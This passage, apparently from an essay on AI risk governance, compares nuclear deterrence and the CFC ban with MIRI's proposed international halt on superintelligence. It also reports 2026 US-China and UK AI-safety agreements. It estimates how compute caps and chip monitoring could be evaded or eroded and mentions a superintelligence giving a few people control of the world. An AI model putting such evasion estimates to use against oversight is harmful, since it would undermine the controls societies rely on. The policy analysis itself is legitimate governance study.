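Drexler also hopes AI will help countries defend themselves without threatening their neighbours. *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024) proposes that rivals jointly deploy defensive systems on a large scale and verify what the other side is doing. He doesn't expect governments to agree to this soon, so he wants analysts to prepare plans now for a time when leaders are frightened enough to use them.

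Drexler's main reason for expecting rivals to cooperate is that AI could make everyone far richer. He assumes that each doubling of a country's resources is worth about the same to it. Suppose a country has half the world's resources and can either share future growth equally or try to seize 90% of everything, and that a failed attempt leaves it no better off than today. If the total will only double, the attempt is worthwhile if it has more than a 54% chance of success. If the total will grow a thousandfold, the chance of success has to be about 92%. This is a good argument if leaders mainly want wealth. Leaders who fear conquest may care more about having a larger share than their rival, and Drexler agrees that abundance alone doesn't make anyone secure.

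Drexler's proposals are only partly an alternative to superintelligence. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his later summary of these ideas, relies on AI with "superintelligent-level capabilities" to design and produce the defences. He would divide the work among many systems with limited tasks and budgets, under human direction, instead of trusting one agent with its own goals. If this works, humanity could be protected without a single AI ruler. His tools for controlling information require much less advanced technology, since banks and health services already use simple versions.

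### Containing nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the best test of whether politics can contain a technology that has no reliable technical defence. Nobody has used one in war since Nagasaki in 1945. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are only nine today. As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had a bomb. Nuclear states have been afraid to attack each other because the other side could retaliate. Export controls and international inspections have made it harder for everyone else to get the materials for a bomb.

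The spread of nuclear weapons is much easier to limit than the spread of a weapon made from common materials would be, because the plants that produce plutonium or highly enriched uranium are expensive and difficult to hide. Even so, North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

Governments have been less successful at eliminating existing weapons. Bostrom notes that both superpowers understood the danger throughout the Cold War and could have saved enormous sums by disarming. The United States alone spent $5.8 trillion on its nuclear forces, in 1996 dollars. Nuclear states have cut their arsenals from 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, which is still enough to devastate civilization.

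The record also allows a rough estimate of the yearly risk. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war in the 77 years since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. One common statistical rule counts an event that has never happened as half an occurrence, which gives a risk of 0.5 divided by 77, or about 0.65% a year.

The 0.65% figure is uncertain because 77 years is a short time. The chance of such a long peace would have been 93% if the risk had been 0.1% a year, and still 21% if it had been 2%. The study of near misses that Bostrom cites implies a risk of at least 1.6% a year during the Cold War, while scholars who think deterrence is very reliable would put the risk well below 0.65%.

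A 0.65% annual chance of nuclear war amounts to about a 48% chance over the next century. Most such wars would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. If one in fifty caused an existential catastrophe, the existential risk would be about 0.013% a year, and humanity's chance of survival would halve every 5,300 years. Deterrence and treaties have therefore given humanity a great deal of time, and might give it much more, but they have not ended the danger.

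### The ban on CFCs

Governments were much more successful at protecting the ozone layer. They signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, thirteen years after scientists discovered that CFCs destroy ozone. Every member of the United Nations has since joined and almost all production of the chemicals the treaty covers has ended. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by about 2040. Bostrom mentions the treaty as a case in which states solved a difficult global problem.

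Phasing out CFCs was easier than nuclear disarmament for several reasons. A few companies made most CFCs, and they could develop substitutes. Richer countries helped poorer ones pay for the change, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Countries could also give up CFCs without exposing themselves to invasion.

The Montreal Protocol could survive some cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that the amount of CFC-11, a banned gas, in the air was falling more slowly than expected. They later traced much of the new pollution to eastern China, and emissions dropped again after the problem became public. By then, somebody had been breaking the ban for several years. This did limited harm to the ozone layer, but a few years of undetected work on an engineered plague or a superintelligence could be fatal.

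A ban on advanced AI would share one advantage with the CFC treaty, because only a few companies can make the chips it needs. In other ways it would be more like nuclear disarmament. Countries expect powerful AI to make them richer and stronger, no harmless substitute offers the same benefits, and a single violation might cause a catastrophe.

### MIRI's plan to halt superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for such a ban is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition meant to include almost every country. MIRI's team estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped but didn't make others follow, somebody else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

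The agreement would limit the number of calculations that developers may use to train an AI:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10^22 | No approval necessary |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the training |
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 calculations, so the rules would prohibit training another model on that scale. People could keep using existing AI, including R1.

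Inspectors would enforce the limit by controlling specialized AI chips. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Someone could still do some training on 16 hidden chips, but at half their top speed the chips would take about two years to perform 10^24 calculations.

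If a country broke the agreement, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt its AI projects by other means. MIRI's team admits that a country with plenty of chips might be able to build a superintelligence before the others could stop it. Destroying the chips and the factories would give the others much more time, perhaps a decade or longer, but it would make the agreement harder to accept.

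### How long a halt could last

The limits would become less effective as researchers found better ways to train AI. In recent years, the number of calculations needed for a given level of ability has fallen to about a third each year. A system that takes 10^24 calculations today would take 10^22 after a hundredfold improvement, and people could then train it without asking anyone. The time before this happens depends on the pace of research:

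| Calculations needed for the same ability | Time until they fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|
| Fall to a third every year, as in recent years | 4 years |
| Halve every year | 7 years |
| Halve every three years | 20 years |
| Halve every ten years | 66 years |

For this reason, MIRI's plan also prohibits research that would make general AI more capable. Its team expects this to be feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and check that approved training projects use only known methods. But ideas are much harder to detect than data centres, and a single idea can make a large difference. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed about sevenfold, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

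Cheaper chips would weaken the agreement too. If the price of computing power keeps halving about every two and a half years, the equivalent of 16 chips that cost $500,000 in 2025 will cost about $5,000 within 17 years. Inspectors would then have to watch home computers, which MIRI's team thinks would be wrong and might not be possible. A halt lasting several decades would therefore probably require governments to slow progress in chips as well as in AI research.

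The plan also gives governments powers they could misuse, such as tracking researchers and controlling data centres. MIRI's team replies that without an agreement, a company might build an aligned superintelligence that gives one to ten people control of the world. This is a good reply to people who would otherwise race to build superintelligence. Watching chip factories and data centres is far less intrusive than making everyone wear a camera, although the difference would shrink if inspectors had to check people's homes.

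The halt is meant to be temporary, and MIRI's team would consider lifting it after alignment researchers had years of success, experts agreed that their methods worked, and governments could prevent misuse. A single AI project under global supervision might then proceed carefully. So the plan doesn't show how humanity could become permanently safe without a superintelligence. During the halt, the dangers from nuclear weapons and engineered disease would also mostly remain, apart from those that more advanced AI would make worse.

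Lifting the halt could itself be dangerous. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred warn in *Automation and Its Discontents* that if governments only stop companies from deploying AI, investors may keep paying for research while they wait for the rules to change. The systems would become more tempting to release each year, and people would have little experience with them when they arrived. MIRI's ban on research is meant to prevent this kind of build-up, which is another reason it matters whether anyone could enforce the ban.

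### Whether governments would agree

MIRI's team concedes that governments are not yet willing to sign a treaty. A serious accident might change their minds. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that relying on one is a good plan, because a small accident may look like a fault that engineers can fix, and a large one may come too late. They suggest that campaigners use anger over lost jobs instead, since workers in many countries could demand a ban together. They consider letting automation speed up so that the anger comes sooner. That seems reckless, and they acknowledge that mass unemployment could also bring authoritarian governments to power and give more skilled people a motive to misuse AI.

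In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. The agreement could reduce the risk that a machine starts a war by mistake, but compliance would be hard to verify, and the agreement doesn't limit how capable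 either country's AI may become.

Britain wants a wider agreement. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announces that Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four aims:

- People can tell when an AI is going wrong and can step in.
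- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable proof exists that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The British government plans to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) explains.

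MIRI's plan will also become harder to carry out if AI can soon do much of the research needed to improve itself. Its team wanted to stop development before such systems existed, because governments would otherwise have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it. The Manchester Compact, as announced, does not limit training, control chips or halt development. Its independent checks and incident reports could still help countries trust one another, and MIRI's plan to introduce its agreement in stages begins with similar measures.
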